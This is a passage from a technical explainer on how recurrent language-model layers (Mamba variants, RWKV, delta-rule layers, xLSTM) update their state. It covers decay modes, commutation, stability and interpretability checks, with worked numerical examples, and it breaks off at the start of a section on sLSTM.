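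At the start of training, the rates in each channel are −1, −2 and so on down to −16, and the offsets correspond to step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. If the step sizes stayed at those values, the time constants would range from less than one to 1,000 tokens. Training changes both the rates and the projections that produce the step sizes.

Since all modes in a channel share the same step size, the ratios between their decay rates never change. In the example, the fast mode's surviving fraction always equals the slow mode's raised to the tenth power, so a token can't clear the slow mode and keep the fast one. Reducing the slow mode to 0.135 of its value takes a step size of 20, which leaves about two billionths of the fast mode. Gu and Dao describe a large step size as resetting the state, but slower modes need a larger step size to reset.

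Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) apply the same restriction to a whole layer in *Shared Phase and Retention Control for Efficient Adaptive Spectral Recurrence*. One input-dependent number rescales the decay rates of all the layer's modes, and they show that the ratios between the rates stay fixed. They chose this partly for efficiency. With 2,048 channels, sharing this number and a second one for rotation made the layer 5.41 times as fast as computing separate controls for each mode, and reduced memory use by 37%.

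Other layers also keep a fixed basis, but their decay rates don't all scale together. Gated linear attention (GLA) computes a separate decay for each coordinate of a head's state, so the ratios between decay rates can change from token to token. RG-LRU, a gated, real-valued relative of the LRU, gives each channel a single state number with its own input-dependent decay, so each channel is one mode.

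All coordinates of a Mamba-1 channel share the same step size at each token, so two coordinates with equal rates A_i decay identically whatever the input. In GLA, a single token can give two coordinates different decays.

Gu and Dao considered making A depend on the input too, but kept it constant for simplicity. They expected similar performance because A affects the decay only through the product Δ_t A. Lahoti and colleagues later found similar performance with constant and input-dependent rates, but they tested layers with only one rate per head, so there were no ratios between rates within a head to change. In Mamba-1, where each channel has several rates, making them input-dependent would keep the modes but let the ratios between their decay rates change with the input.

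*An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) gives direct evidence that the split into modes holds in trained models. Bhattacharya calculated each mode's contribution separately, then summed them to rebuild the layer's output. Across released Mamba-1 models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the result matched the standard implementation to within 2.3 parts in ten million. This confirms the algebra and the code, but it doesn't show that any single mode has a recognizable function.

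### Why constant-rate tools fail

Many standard tools for linear systems assume that both the modes and their decay rates are constant. Mamba's modes form a fixed basis, but their decay rates depend on the input, so these tools fail.

A convolution kernel is a list of weights, one for each lag, that a layer with constant matrices applies at every position. S4 computes such a kernel once and uses it for the whole text. In Mamba, the same lag can correspond to very different decays. Two tokens with a step size of 0.1 each leave 82% of the fast mode, while two with a step size of 2 each leave 2%. Measuring the lag as the sum of the step sizes would remove this variation, but it still wouldn't give a single kernel, because B_s and C_t also change from token to token.

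Frequency response has a similar problem. It describes how much a system amplifies and delays a wave of each frequency. This works when the matrices are constant, because the output wave then has the same frequency as the input. Suppose a channel receives a constant input of 1 while the other channels make its step size alternate between 0.1 and 2. With B = 1 in the fast mode, the released code eventually produces a state that alternates between 2.18 and 2.29, so the output contains a frequency that was not in the channel's own input. Doubling the input to the whole layer also doesn't double the output, because it changes the step sizes, writes and reads.

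A mode doesn't have a single time constant in tokens, because −1/A_i measures clock time and the step size varies with the input. The fast mode's time constant is 10 tokens when the step size is 0.1 and half a token when the step size is 2. At the same step sizes, the slow mode's time constants are 100 tokens and 5 tokens. A histogram of these time constants over real text would be more informative than one number.

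The correct average decay per token over a stretch of text comes from averaging the step sizes and then taking the exponential. In the example, the mean step size is 1.05, so the fast mode's average decay is exp(−1.05) = 0.350 per token, and the fraction that survives both tokens is 0.350² = 0.122. Averaging the two decays directly gives 0.520, whose square is 0.270, more than twice the correct fraction.

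Balanced truncation, the usual Gramian-based way to shrink a state, has a bound on the error it introduces. Bhattacharya notes that this bound is for systems with constant matrices and covers a rebalanced version of the system, so it doesn't apply to deleting modes from a Mamba layer. The exact sum over modes still gives the error in the channel's output on any particular text.

### Mamba-2: one decay for a whole head

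Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified the transition further to make better use of GPUs, which are fastest at multiplying large matrices. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, typically with 64 or 128 channels each. A head has one trained negative rate a and one step size Δ_t per token, and so one decay α_t = exp(Δ_t a). If x_t is the vector of inputs to the head's P channels, the state is an N-by-P matrix H_t with the update

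H_t = α_t H_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_tᵀ,  y_t = H_tᵀ C_t.

Column p of H_t is the state of channel p. The columns never mix, and they share the same decay, write vector and read vector. Each head has its own rate, step size and inputs. All heads normally share B_t and C_t, though when the model is split across several GPUs, they may be shared only within groups of heads. Dao and Gu compared this with other ways of sharing, at similar parameter counts and the same total state size, and it performed best.

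In Mamba-2, each channel's transition is α_t I, a multiple of the identity matrix. Every basis diagonalizes this matrix, so the dynamics do not single out any modes.

For example, suppose that a channel has the state (3, 1) and the read vector (1, 1). The first coordinate contributes 3 to the output and the second contributes 1. We can also write the state in terms of the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), as 2 times the first plus 1 times the second. The read vector gives 2 for the first direction and 0 for the second, so their contributions are 4 and 0. Both decompositions are exact, and both stay separate under every future input, but the output appears to come from two modes in the first decomposition and only one in the second.

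Some quantities don't depend on this choice. The weight that a head gives to the input from step s is

exp(a (τ_t − τ_s)) Δ_s (C_t · B_s),

where the dot product C_t · B_s measures how well the read at t matches the write at s. A change of basis transforms B_s and C_t in opposite ways and leaves their dot product unchanged. The head's decay is also unambiguous. Within one head, all old contents fade at the same rate, and any selection among them comes from the match between writes and reads. For a model to keep fast and slow memories at the same time, it must put them in different heads.

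The original coordinates may still be useful because of a step outside the recurrence. By default, Dao and Gu pass each entry of B_t and C_t through SiLU, a nonlinear function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. After a rotation of the coordinates, the entries of the new B_t would generally not be SiLU outputs of this kind. Training could therefore give the original coordinates separate functions. Evidence for that would have to come from the writes and reads on real text, because the transition is the same in all directions.

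Bhattacharya does split Mamba-2's output by its original coordinates, but their contributions add up exactly only before the layer normalizes its output. This normalization comes after the read and rescales many numbers by a factor that depends on all of them.

The loss of separate rates has done little visible harm to language modelling. On a set of standard tasks, Dao and Gu report an average accuracy of 60.2% for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters and 59.9% for Mamba-1 with 2.8 billion, after training on the same data. Mamba-2's faster algorithm also allows a larger state, which may have made up for the simpler transition. Lahoti and colleagues consider Mamba-2 the weaker design when both models are equally efficient per generated token.

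Mamba-2's code uses the identity for accumulated step sizes. It divides the text into chunks, computes running totals of Δ_t a within each chunk, subtracts one total from another and takes the exponential of the difference. Each difference is zero or negative, so its exponential never exceeds 1, which avoids the overflow problem of the running-sum form.

### Mamba-3: rotations in fixed planes

The modes of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 can only shrink between writes. Such a layer has no natural way to follow something that cycles, such as whether a count is odd or even. Lahoti and colleagues therefore let the input rotate the state as well. Mamba-3 divides the N coordinates into N/2 fixed pairs, each of which forms a plane. At every token, it multiplies the state by

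α_t R_t,

where α_t is again one decay for the whole head, and R_t rotates plane k by the angle Δ_t θ_k(t). The input sets each θ_k(t), and in Mamba-3 it also sets the rate a_t in α_t = exp(Δ_t a_t).

Because the planes are the same for every token, the transitions have a fixed complex basis. If we write the two coordinates of plane k as one complex number, each token multiplies that number by α_t exp(iΔ_t θ_k(t)). Over several tokens, the decays multiply and the angles add. For example, if one token has a decay of 0.9 and an angle of 30 degrees, and the next has a decay of 0.5 and an angle of 90 degrees, together they shrink the state to 45% of its length and turn it by 120 degrees, so (1, 0) becomes (−0.225, 0.390).

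The clock description only partly covers Mamba-3. In Mamba-1, the accumulated step size is enough to calculate the decay of every mode. Mamba-3 also requires the accumulated angle of each plane, and the ratio between two planes' angles can vary because θ_k(t) changes with the token.

The rotations partly restore what Mamba-2 lost. Two planes that turn by different angles at some token have different complex multipliers there, so the dynamics distinguish them unless the angles are exact opposites or differ by full turns. Two planes that always turned together could still be mixed without affecting the transitions, and if every angle were zero, the transition would be the same as Mamba-2's. How clearly a trained Mamba-3 head separates into planes therefore depends on the angles it produces on real text.

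Mamba-3 also changes the write, which now uses both the current token and the previous one. With a weight w_t between 0 and 1 that the input sets, the state of one channel changes by

h_t = α_t R_t (h_{t−1} + (1 − w_t) Δ_t B_{t−1} u_{t−1}) + w_t Δ_t B_t u_t.

The layer adds more of the previous token's write to the old state, applies the decay and rotation, and then adds part of the current token's write. Setting w_t = 1 gives the write used in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, while w_t = 1/2 gives the trapezoidal rule, which approximates an integral using the average of the integrand's values at the two endpoints.

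This write doesn't affect the modes, since the commutation criterion involves only the transitions. However, a small step size no longer guarantees that a token contributes little to the state, because the next token can strengthen its write. Suppose that w = 1/2 throughout, the rate is −1 and there is no rotation. A token with a step size of 0.1 first writes with a coefficient of 0.05. If the next token has a step size of 2, it raises that coefficient to 1.05, which the decay factor of 0.135 then reduces to 0.142. Without the second part of the write, only 0.007 would remain.

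Lahoti and colleagues derive the new write as a more accurate approximation of a continuous system, but accuracy is probably not why it helps. The improved error bound requires w_t to stay close to 1/2 when steps are small, and they found that models performed better without this constraint. In practice, the new write lets the layer combine neighbouring tokens without the short convolution of earlier versions. In their models with 440 million parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 15.72 for Mamba-3 and 15.85 with the convolution added back. Removing the trained offsets that Mamba-3 adds to B_t and C_t raised perplexity to 16.49, and removing the two-token write as well raised it to 16.68.

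The sharing scheme is the same as in Mamba-2. The channels of a head have the same decay, rotations and write weight, but each has its own inputs and state. All heads share the projections for B_t and C_t, and each head adds its own trained offsets to them. The multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) variant writes and reads along several vectors per token, four in the main experiments. At 1.5 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy from 56.4% to 57.6%. MIMO keeps the same transition and state size, so the planes are also unchanged.

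For each plane, the code keeps a running sum Θ_t of the angles so far, rotates each write and read vector backwards by the sum at that token, and applies only the decay α_t, not the rotation, to the stored state. In the two-token example, suppose the state was (1, 0) when the running sum was zero, and the read vector is (1, 0). The stored state becomes (0.45, 0), and rotating the read vector back by 120 degrees gives (−0.5, −0.866). Their dot product is −0.225, which is the first coordinate the state would have if it were rotated directly. Many attention models use a similar method, rotary position embedding, to represent the distance between tokens. The angle in that method depends only on how many tokens lie between two positions, whereas in Mamba-3 it depends on what those tokens are.

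Folding the rotations into the writes and reads lets Mamba-3 reuse the fast algorithm for a single decay per head, but it can mislead someone who inspects the stored state. The stored state's transition is a multiple of the identity, as in Mamba-2, and the rotation planes appear only in the writes and reads. The stored coordinates are in a moving basis, so a single coordinate is not a fixed component of the state. Rotating a plane never moves anything out of it, so setting both of its coordinates to zero removes the same plane on every text. An experimenter who wants to delete a fixed component of a Mamba-3 state should therefore delete whole planes.

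## RWKV and the delta rule: transitions that mix channels within a head

All three versions of Mamba use the same basis, real or complex, for every input. RWKV also used a fixed basis through its sixth version, but the seventh gave it up by adopting a form of the delta rule. This rule erases part of what the state holds under the current key before writing a new value there. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layers in the Qwen and Kimi models listed earlier, are also built on the delta rule.

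### RWKV-4 to RWKV-6: a separate decay for each channel

Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, describe version 4, which stores two numbers per channel. At each token, the layer computes a key k_t and a value v_t for the channel, here both single numbers, and updates

n_t = e^{−w} n_{t−1} + e^{k_t} v_t,  d_t = e^{−w} d_{t−1} + e^{k_t}.

The output is essentially n_t/d_t, a weighted average of the values so far, except that the current token gets an extra trained weight. If the decay e^{−w} is 0.9 and two tokens have keys of 0 and values of 1 and 3, the average without the extra weight is 3.9/1.9, or about 2.05.

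The decay is a trained constant, so every channel is a mode with a fixed rate. The update is linear, and no channel affects another. The read is nonlinear because it divides n_t by d_t, so doubling both leaves the output unchanged instead of doubling it.

RWKV-5 and RWKV-6, which Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, introduced together, drop the division and give each head a matrix as its state. In the layout used above for Mamba-2, the state H_t has one row per key coordinate and one column per value coordinate, and RWKV-6 updates it by

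H_t = diag(w_t) H_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ.

Here diag(w_t) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of w_t. The key k_t corresponds to Mamba's write vector B_t, and the query q_t (RWKV's "receptance") corresponds to C_t. In RWKV-5, w is a trained constant, so every row has a fixed decay. In RWKV-6, the input sets a new decay for every row at every token.

RWKV-6 is therefore the first version with an input-dependent transition, but its basis is still fixed, because its transitions are diagonal matrices, which commute. Each key coordinate is a mode that holds one row of the state. As in GLA, each row has its own decay, so one token can nearly clear the first row and keep the second, and the next token can do the opposite.

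RWKV-6 computes its decays, keys and values from a mixture of the current token and the previous one. Swapping two tokens therefore changes the decays themselves, so Rochau's swap test can show a difference even though all the transitions commute. An experimenter should instead record the transition matrices on a text and multiply them in both orders.

### The delta rule: erase, then write

A layer that only decays and adds cannot replace one stored item. Suppose a head has two key coordinates and one value column, and it has stored the value 5 under the key (1, 0), so its state is (5, 0). If a later token has the same key and the value 2, addition changes the state to (7, 0), and a query of (1, 0) returns 7 instead of 2. Decay would shrink the 5, but it would also shrink whatever else the affected rows hold.

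The delta rule reads the value stored under the current key, which is 5, removes it and writes 2, leaving (2, 0). A number β_t, which the input sets, controls how much of the old value to replace. With β = 0.5, the result would be 3.5, halfway between the old value and the new. For a state with any number of value columns, the update is

H_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) H_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ.

The product k_tᵀH_{t−1} is the old value stored under the key, and multiplying it by β_t k_t gives the part to subtract. DeltaNet, which Schlag and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses this update. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to train it efficiently on GPUs.

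For a key of length 1, the transition I − βkkᵀ multiplies the component along k by 1 − β and leaves perpendicular components unchanged, so β = 1 removes everything along k. With a shorter key, the same β removes less. The original DeltaNet divided each key by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so a key with 128 equal entries had a squared length of 1/128, and even β = 1 erased less than 1% of the content along it. Yang and colleagues scaled keys to length 1 instead, which reduced perplexity from 31.12 to 28.03 in a model with 340 million parameters.

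Targeted erasing helps with recall but not with every task. On small synthetic tasks, DeltaNet retrieved values from noisy text with 100% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for Mamba and 81.6% for GLA. On a memorization task, it scored 52.8%, below Mamba's 89.5% and GLA's 63.3%.

DeltaNet can also be slow to clear its state, since each token erases along only one direction. Gated DeltaNet, from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, adds one decay α_t per head, which makes the transition

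α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ).

A small α_t clears the head's whole state at once, and when α_t is near 1 the state changes almost only through the delta rule. At 1.3 billion parameters, DeltaNet found a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of text 18.6% of the time, Mamba-2 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. On a simpler pass-key test at twice that length, DeltaNet scored 98.8%, Mamba-2 30.4% and Gated DeltaNet 91.8%, so the decay can slightly reduce accuracy when the main difficulty is keeping one item for a long time.

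### Two keys that don't commute

A single delta-rule transition is easy to diagonalize, because it is symmetric and its eigenvectors are the key and the directions perpendicular to it. The trouble is that another token brings another key. Let β = 1 for two tokens, with k = (1, 0) for one and k = (1, 1)/√2 for the other. Their transitions are

K₁ with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1),  K₂ with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

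The products in the two orders are

K₁K₂ with rows (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5),  K₂K₁ with rows (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5).

The commutator K₁K₂ − K₂K₁ has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), so by the commutation criterion no fixed basis diagonalizes both matrices. If the state starts at (1, 0) and we ignore the writes, applying the token with key (1, 0) first erases the state completely. Applying the token with the diagonal key first turns the state into (0.5, −0.5), and the other token then leaves (0, −0.5). Erasing along the diagonal moves some of the content into the second coordinate, where a key of (1, 0) can't remove it.

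For two unit keys at an angle θ, with strengths β and β′, the size of the commutator (the most it can stretch a vector) is ½ββ′|sin 2θ|. It is zero when the keys are parallel or perpendicular and largest at 45 degrees, the angle in the example. At 80 degrees, with both strengths equal to 1, it is still 0.17. Gated DeltaNet only multiplies it by the two decays. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex KDA* that these decays are single numbers and factor out of any product of transitions. Gated DeltaNet therefore mixes directions exactly as DeltaNet does.

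The changing directions don't make the state unstable. For a unit key, applying I − βkkᵀ to a state h changes its squared length from ‖h‖² to

‖h‖² − β(2 − β)(k·h)².

The subtracted term is never negative when β is between 0 and 2, so no sequence of such transitions can amplify the state. Squared length therefore serves as a shared energy for all tokens in the earlier energy test, with ρ = 1 for DeltaNet. This rules out growth but doesn't guarantee forgetting, since anything perpendicular to all later keys stays in the state indefinitely. If the decay α_t in Gated DeltaNet never exceeds some number below 1, old contents fade at a guaranteed rate. Both guarantees depend on the length of the keys. For example, with β = 1 and a key of length 2, the transition multiplies the state's component along the key by −3.

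### When a head splits into smaller blocks

A head without a fixed basis may still split into blocks if every transition preserves the same complementary subspaces. For the delta rule, whether the head splits this way depends only on the keys.

When β is not zero, any subspace W that I − βkkᵀ preserves must either contain the key k or be perpendicular to it. The transition maps each x in W to x − β(k·x)k, which is also in W, so the difference β(k·x)k must be in W. If k·x is nonzero for some x in W, then W contains k. Otherwise, k is perpendicular to all of W.

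Now suppose that the head splits into complementary subspaces that every transition preserves. A key can't be perpendicular to all of them, because together they span the head, and it can't lie in two of them, because they share only the zero vector. Each key therefore lies in exactly one subspace and is perpendicular to the rest, so a head with the pure delta rule splits only if its keys fall into mutually orthogonal groups.

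Linking every two keys that are not perpendicular gives the finest split. Keys connected by a chain of links must be in the same group, and the span of each group is a block that can't be divided further. For example, a head with four key coordinates that produces only the keys (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 has two blocks, the first two coordinates and the last two. Adding the key (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2 would link the groups and leave one block of four coordinates. Directions perpendicular to every key stay empty if the state starts empty, because the layer also writes only along keys.

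Over all possible inputs, a DeltaNet head almost certainly has just one group. Its key changes continuously with the layer's input, and two nearly parallel keys are always in the same group, so changing the input gradually can't move the key to a different group. Real text produces only a discrete set of inputs, so separate groups are possible there, but DeltaNet's design makes them unlikely. It passes keys through SiLU, whose outputs never fall below about −0.28, before scaling them to length 1, and keys with mostly positive entries are perpendicular only if their large entries are in mostly different coordinates.

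This can be checked on a trained model:

1. Run the model on a large, varied sample of text and record each head's keys k and strengths β.
2. Average the matrices kkᵀ over all tokens and compute the eigenvectors of the average. If the keys form orthogonal groups and no eigenvalue repeats, each eigenvector lies within one group.
3. Put eigenvectors in the same group when individual keys have large components along both.
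4. For each proposed group, let E be the perpendicular projection onto its span. On new text, measure β‖Ek‖‖(I − E)k‖ for every token, which is the size of EA − AE for that token's transition A.

The evidence comes from the measure in the last step, not from the eigenvectors in the second, because any average of kkᵀ has a full set of eigenvectors. The measure is zero when the key lies entirely inside or outside the group and reaches β/2 when half of the key's squared length is in the group. A key with 99% of its squared length in one group still gives about 0.1β, so a split that looks nearly clean can allow substantial mixing over many tokens.

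### RWKV-7: a diagonal part and an erase

RWKV-7 combines RWKV-6's separate decays with an erase. In the layout used here, the update that Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, introduced is

H_t = (diag(w_t) − (a_t ⊙ κ_t) κ_tᵀ) H_{t−1} + k̃_t v_tᵀ,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The unit-length removal key κ_t selects the old value to erase. The entries of a_t, each between 0 and 1, set how strongly to erase in each key coordinate, and the replacement key k̃_t determines where the new value goes.

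If a_t were zero, the transition would be the same as in RWKV-6. Otherwise, for two different key coordinates i and j, the transition has the entry −a_i κ_i κ_j, which moves part of row j into row i. These entries change with the token, and removal keys at different angles give transitions that don't commute. Rochau therefore places RWKV-7 outside the class of layers with a fixed basis, except in degenerate cases.

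The layer computes the removal and replacement keys by scaling the channels of one vector, with separate factors for each key. For the removal key, these factors are trained constants that range from about −5.3 to 9.4 in the released model. Some channels therefore have opposite signs in the two keys, so a token can erase along one direction and write along a very different one, whereas DeltaNet always uses the same direction for both.

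Peng and colleagues keep the decays w_t above 0.545 for stable training. Decay alone therefore needs at least four tokens to reduce a row to a tenth of its size, and any faster forgetting must come from the erase. The erase also seems to keep the state's entries in a reasonable range. They can grow into the thousands in RWKV-6 but generally stay stable in RWKV-7.

At about 3 billion parameters, RWKV-7 averages 71.5% on nine English benchmarks and RWKV-6 averages 62.9%. However, RWKV-7 was trained on 5.6 trillion tokens and RWKV-6 on 2.5 trillion, and the models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much the new transition contributed.

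Separate decays for each channel make it harder to split a head into independent blocks. Under the pure delta rule, two tokens with the perpendicular keys (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have commuting transitions, and the key directions are modes. If the two coordinates also decay by factors of 0.9 and 0.6, the decay matrix in the basis of these keys has rows (0.75, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.75), and its off-diagonal entries mix the two directions.

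More generally, suppose that the layer can produce the same erase with two different decay vectors, w and w′. If both transitions preserve a subspace, so does their difference, diag(w − w′). If the entries of w − w′ are all different, that subspace must be spanned by coordinate axes. The erase must preserve it too. Because every entry of a_t is positive, each removal key must therefore be zero outside one group of coordinates.

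The groups must therefore consist of separate coordinates, since orthogonality alone is no longer enough. This makes a trained model simpler to check, because one can look directly at which coordinates the removal keys use together, without searching for a basis. RWKV-7 does not pass its keys through a function that produces exact zeros, so an exact split would be surprising unless training had set some weights to zero.

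Each RWKV-7 transition looks stable on its own. Peng and colleagues prove that it is diagonalizable, with real eigenvalues between −1 and 1, at most one of them negative. They also prove that products of transitions stay bounded if a_t is the same at every token. In that case, one rescaling of the coordinates makes all the transitions symmetric, which gives them a shared energy that none of them can increase. The trained models let a_t vary, so the proof doesn't cover them, though the team reports no problems in practice.

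The state can grow even when every transition's eigenvalues are below 1, as an example with two key coordinates shows. Every decay is 0.99. One token has κ = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (0.99, 0.01), and the other has κ = (0.8, 0.6) and a = (0.01, 0.99). Both transitions have eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.63, but their product has an eigenvalue of 1.13, so alternating the tokens makes the state grow by 13% with every pair. These values are within RWKV-7's allowed ranges, though real text may never produce such a sequence.

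### Newer layers with per-channel gates

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which replaces Gated DeltaNet's single decay with one decay per key coordinate. Its transition is (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) diag(α_t), where α_t is now a vector. KDA has spread quickly. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3 as a production version of Kimi Linear, scaled up from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and Siems and colleagues list recent models from Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI that also use KDA.

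KDA's decay and erase generally don't commute, even within one token. Siems and colleagues show that they commute only if β k_i k_j (α_i − α_j) = 0 for every pair of coordinates, so all coordinates with a nonzero key entry must have the same decay. The restriction on blocks is the same as in RWKV-7, because comparing two tokens with the same key but different decays again leaves only groups of coordinates as possible blocks. But KDA can't amplify the state, because neither the decay nor the erase ever lengthens a vector.

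In KDA, a single number β_t still controls the whole edit, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes as a limitation. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, May 2026) separates erasing from writing, using an erase gate b_t with one entry per key coordinate and a write gate with one entry per value coordinate. If all the entries of both gates equal β_t, the layer becomes KDA. The write gate only rescales the new value and doesn't affect the transition.

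The erase gate b_t has nearly the same effect as a_t in RWKV-7, but it applies to the read instead of the subtraction. RWKV-7 reads the old value with κ_t and subtracts it along a_t ⊙ κ_t, while Gated DeltaNet-2 reads with b_t ⊙ k_t and subtracts along k_t. In both layers, the two directions can differ, which allows the state to grow. The keys and gates from the RWKV-7 example give the same 13% growth per pair in Gated DeltaNet-2.

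| Layer | Transition for each value column | Fixed basis? | Can transitions lengthen the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-5 | diag(w) | Yes, with constant rates | No |
| RWKV-6 | diag(w_t) | Yes | No |
| DeltaNet | I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ | No | No, for unit keys and β_t from 0 to 2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) | No | No, under the same conditions |
| KDA | (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) diag(α_t) | No | No, under the same conditions |
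| RWKV-7 | diag(w_t) − (a_t ⊙ κ_t) κ_tᵀ | No | Yes |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | (I − k_t (b_t ⊙ k_t)ᵀ) diag(α_t) | No | Yes |

### Value columns and heads stay separate

The mixing in all these layers happens between key coordinates, which are the rows of the state. The columns never mix. If A_t is the transition of a DeltaNet head, column p of its state changes by

h_p(t) = A_t h_p(t−1) + β_t v_p(t) k_t.

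This formula updates each column without using the others. Every column has the same transition and receives its write along the same key, scaled by its own entry of the value vector. For example, suppose a head has stored the values 5 and −1 under the key (1, 0), so its columns are (5, 0) and (−1, 0). A token with the key (1, 1)/√2, a value of zero and β = 1 turns them into (2.5, −2.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The second result would be the same whatever the first column contained. The other layers in the table have different formulas for the write, but their columns are also independent.

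A head with a 128-by-128 state therefore applies the same recurrence to 128 columns of 128 numbers each. The 128-by-128 transitions are enough to study the mixing, without a matrix that acts on all 16,384 numbers. Setting a column to zero at every step also leaves the head's other columns unchanged, but zeroing a row would usually change the other rows.

The split into columns is exact but not unique. Any fixed, invertible linear recombination of the columns gives new columns that follow the same transition and are just as independent. The dynamics therefore don't single out any direction among the values, just as Mamba-2's don't single out any within a channel's state. Like Mamba-2, RWKV-7 normalizes its output after the read, so the columns' contributions add up exactly only before normalization.

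Heads don't mix in the update either, even when they share keys. Qwen3-Next has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and each Gated DeltaNet layer has 16 sets of queries and keys for 32 heads, according to *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The two heads that share a key have their own gates and 128-by-128 states, and neither state enters the other's update. Because a scalar decay doesn't affect the orthogonal groups, the two heads must split in the same way, if they split at all, so checking the 16 sets of keys would cover all 32 heads.

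## xLSTM: the matrix-memory cell and the memory-mixing cell

Delta-rule layers change the directions in which the state decays, but their updates stay linear in the state. xLSTM has two kinds of cell: one is simpler than a delta-rule layer, and the other isn't linear in its state at all. Both revise the Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), a gated network from the 1990s that led text generation until attention-based models overtook it after 2017. An LSTM cell stores a number c and updates it by

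c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t z_t,

where z_t is new content, the forget gate f_t sets how much of the old content to keep, and the input gate i_t sets how much to write. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, developed this design in two directions. Their mLSTM cell stores a matrix instead of a number and computes its gates from the input alone. Their sLSTM cell still stores single numbers, but its gates also depend on the previous outputs of other cells, which they call memory mixing.

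### mLSTM: one decay for a whole matrix

With one row per key coordinate and one column per value coordinate, as in the earlier matrix states, an mLSTM head updates

H_t = f_t H_{t−1} + i_t k_t v_tᵀ,  n_t = f_t n_{t−1} + i_t k_t,

and its output is

y_t = o_t ⊙ H_tᵀq_t / max(|n_t · q_t|, 1).

The vector n_t, called the normalizer, is a running sum of keys with the same weights as the stored values. The output gate o_t scales each entry of the result by a number between 0 and 1. If x_t is the vector that the layer receives at token t, the other two gates are single numbers per head,

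f_t = σ(w_f · x_t + b_f),  i_t = exp(w_i · x_t + b_i),

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^{−a}). The original design also allows an exponential forget gate.

Neither gate depends on the state, so every column of H_t has the transition f_t I. mLSTM is therefore in the same class as Mamba-2, with one decay per head and no unique modes. The normalizer doesn't change this, because Rochau treats it as one more value column whose value is always 1.

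In Mamba-2, a single step size controls both the decay and the write, so writing a token more strongly also makes the state decay more. An mLSTM head controls them separately, with a forget gate for the decay and an input gate for the write. Beck and colleagues compared constant and input-dependent gates in models with about 400 million parameters. Perplexity was 13.95 with both gates constant, 13.69 when only the input gate depended on the input, 13.58 when only the forget gate did, and 13.43 when both did. An input-dependent transition therefore helps, but half of the full improvement is possible with constant decay.

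The exponential input gate lets a later token override an earlier one. Suppose a head with no decay and an output gate of 1 stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) with an input gate of 1, and later stores 2 under the same key with an input gate of e⁵ ≈ 148.4. A query of (1, 0) then returns (5 + 148.4 × 2)/149.4 ≈ 2.02. mLSTM keeps the 5 in its state but outweighs it, whereas the delta rule would erase it. A value stored under the perpendicular key (0, 1) is unaffected, because its query uses a different entry of the normalizer. Replacing the value under (1, 0) again would require an even larger gate, or some decay in between.

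### Division after the recurrence

The example also shows why the output isn't additive. With only the first write, the output would be 5, and with only the second it would be 2. Together they give 2.02, not 7. The two writes add exactly in H_t and n_t, but the division that follows doesn't preserve this additivity.

With the denominator held at 149.4, the first write contributes 0.03 and the second 1.99, which sum to the actual output of 2.02. These contributions don't predict the effect of removing a write. Removing the second write from both H_t and n_t raises the output to 5, even though its contribution was positive. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether an intervention also changes the normalizer. This choice doesn't affect the output when |n_t · q_t| stays below 1 before and after the intervention, because the denominator is then 1 and the output is additive.

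In *xLSTM 7B* (2025), Beck, Pöppel and colleagues put a normalization layer after the division, separately for each head. Such a layer removes any positive factor shared by all its inputs, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The mLSTM division scales all of a head's values by the same factor, so the layer should almost completely cancel the division. The output still isn't additive, because the model normalizes after the read, as Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 do.

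### The stabilizer changes the stored numbers

An exponential gate overflows 32-bit floating point when its argument exceeds about 88. To avoid this, both xLSTM cells keep an additional number,

m_t = max(ln f_t + m_{t−1}, ln i_t),

and store H_t and n_t multiplied by e^{−m_t}. The update then uses the gates

f̂_t = exp(ln f_t + m_{t−1} − m_t),  î_t = exp(ln i_t − m_t),

neither of which can exceed 1. The threshold of 1 in the mLSTM denominator becomes e^{−m_t}, so the common factor cancels and the output stays the same. Beck and colleagues (2024) prove for sLSTM that the choice of m_t affects neither the output nor the gradients.

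Anyone inspecting a stored state needs to undo this scaling by multiplying the state by e^{m_t}, and to read the decay from f_t rather than f̂. In the example, m rises from 0 to 5 at the second write. The true forget gate is 1, but f̂ is e^{−5}, or about 0.007, so the token seems to erase more than 99% of the memory. The stored state is in a moving basis of the simplest kind, with one changing scale factor for the whole head.

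### sLSTM: gates that depend on earlier outputs

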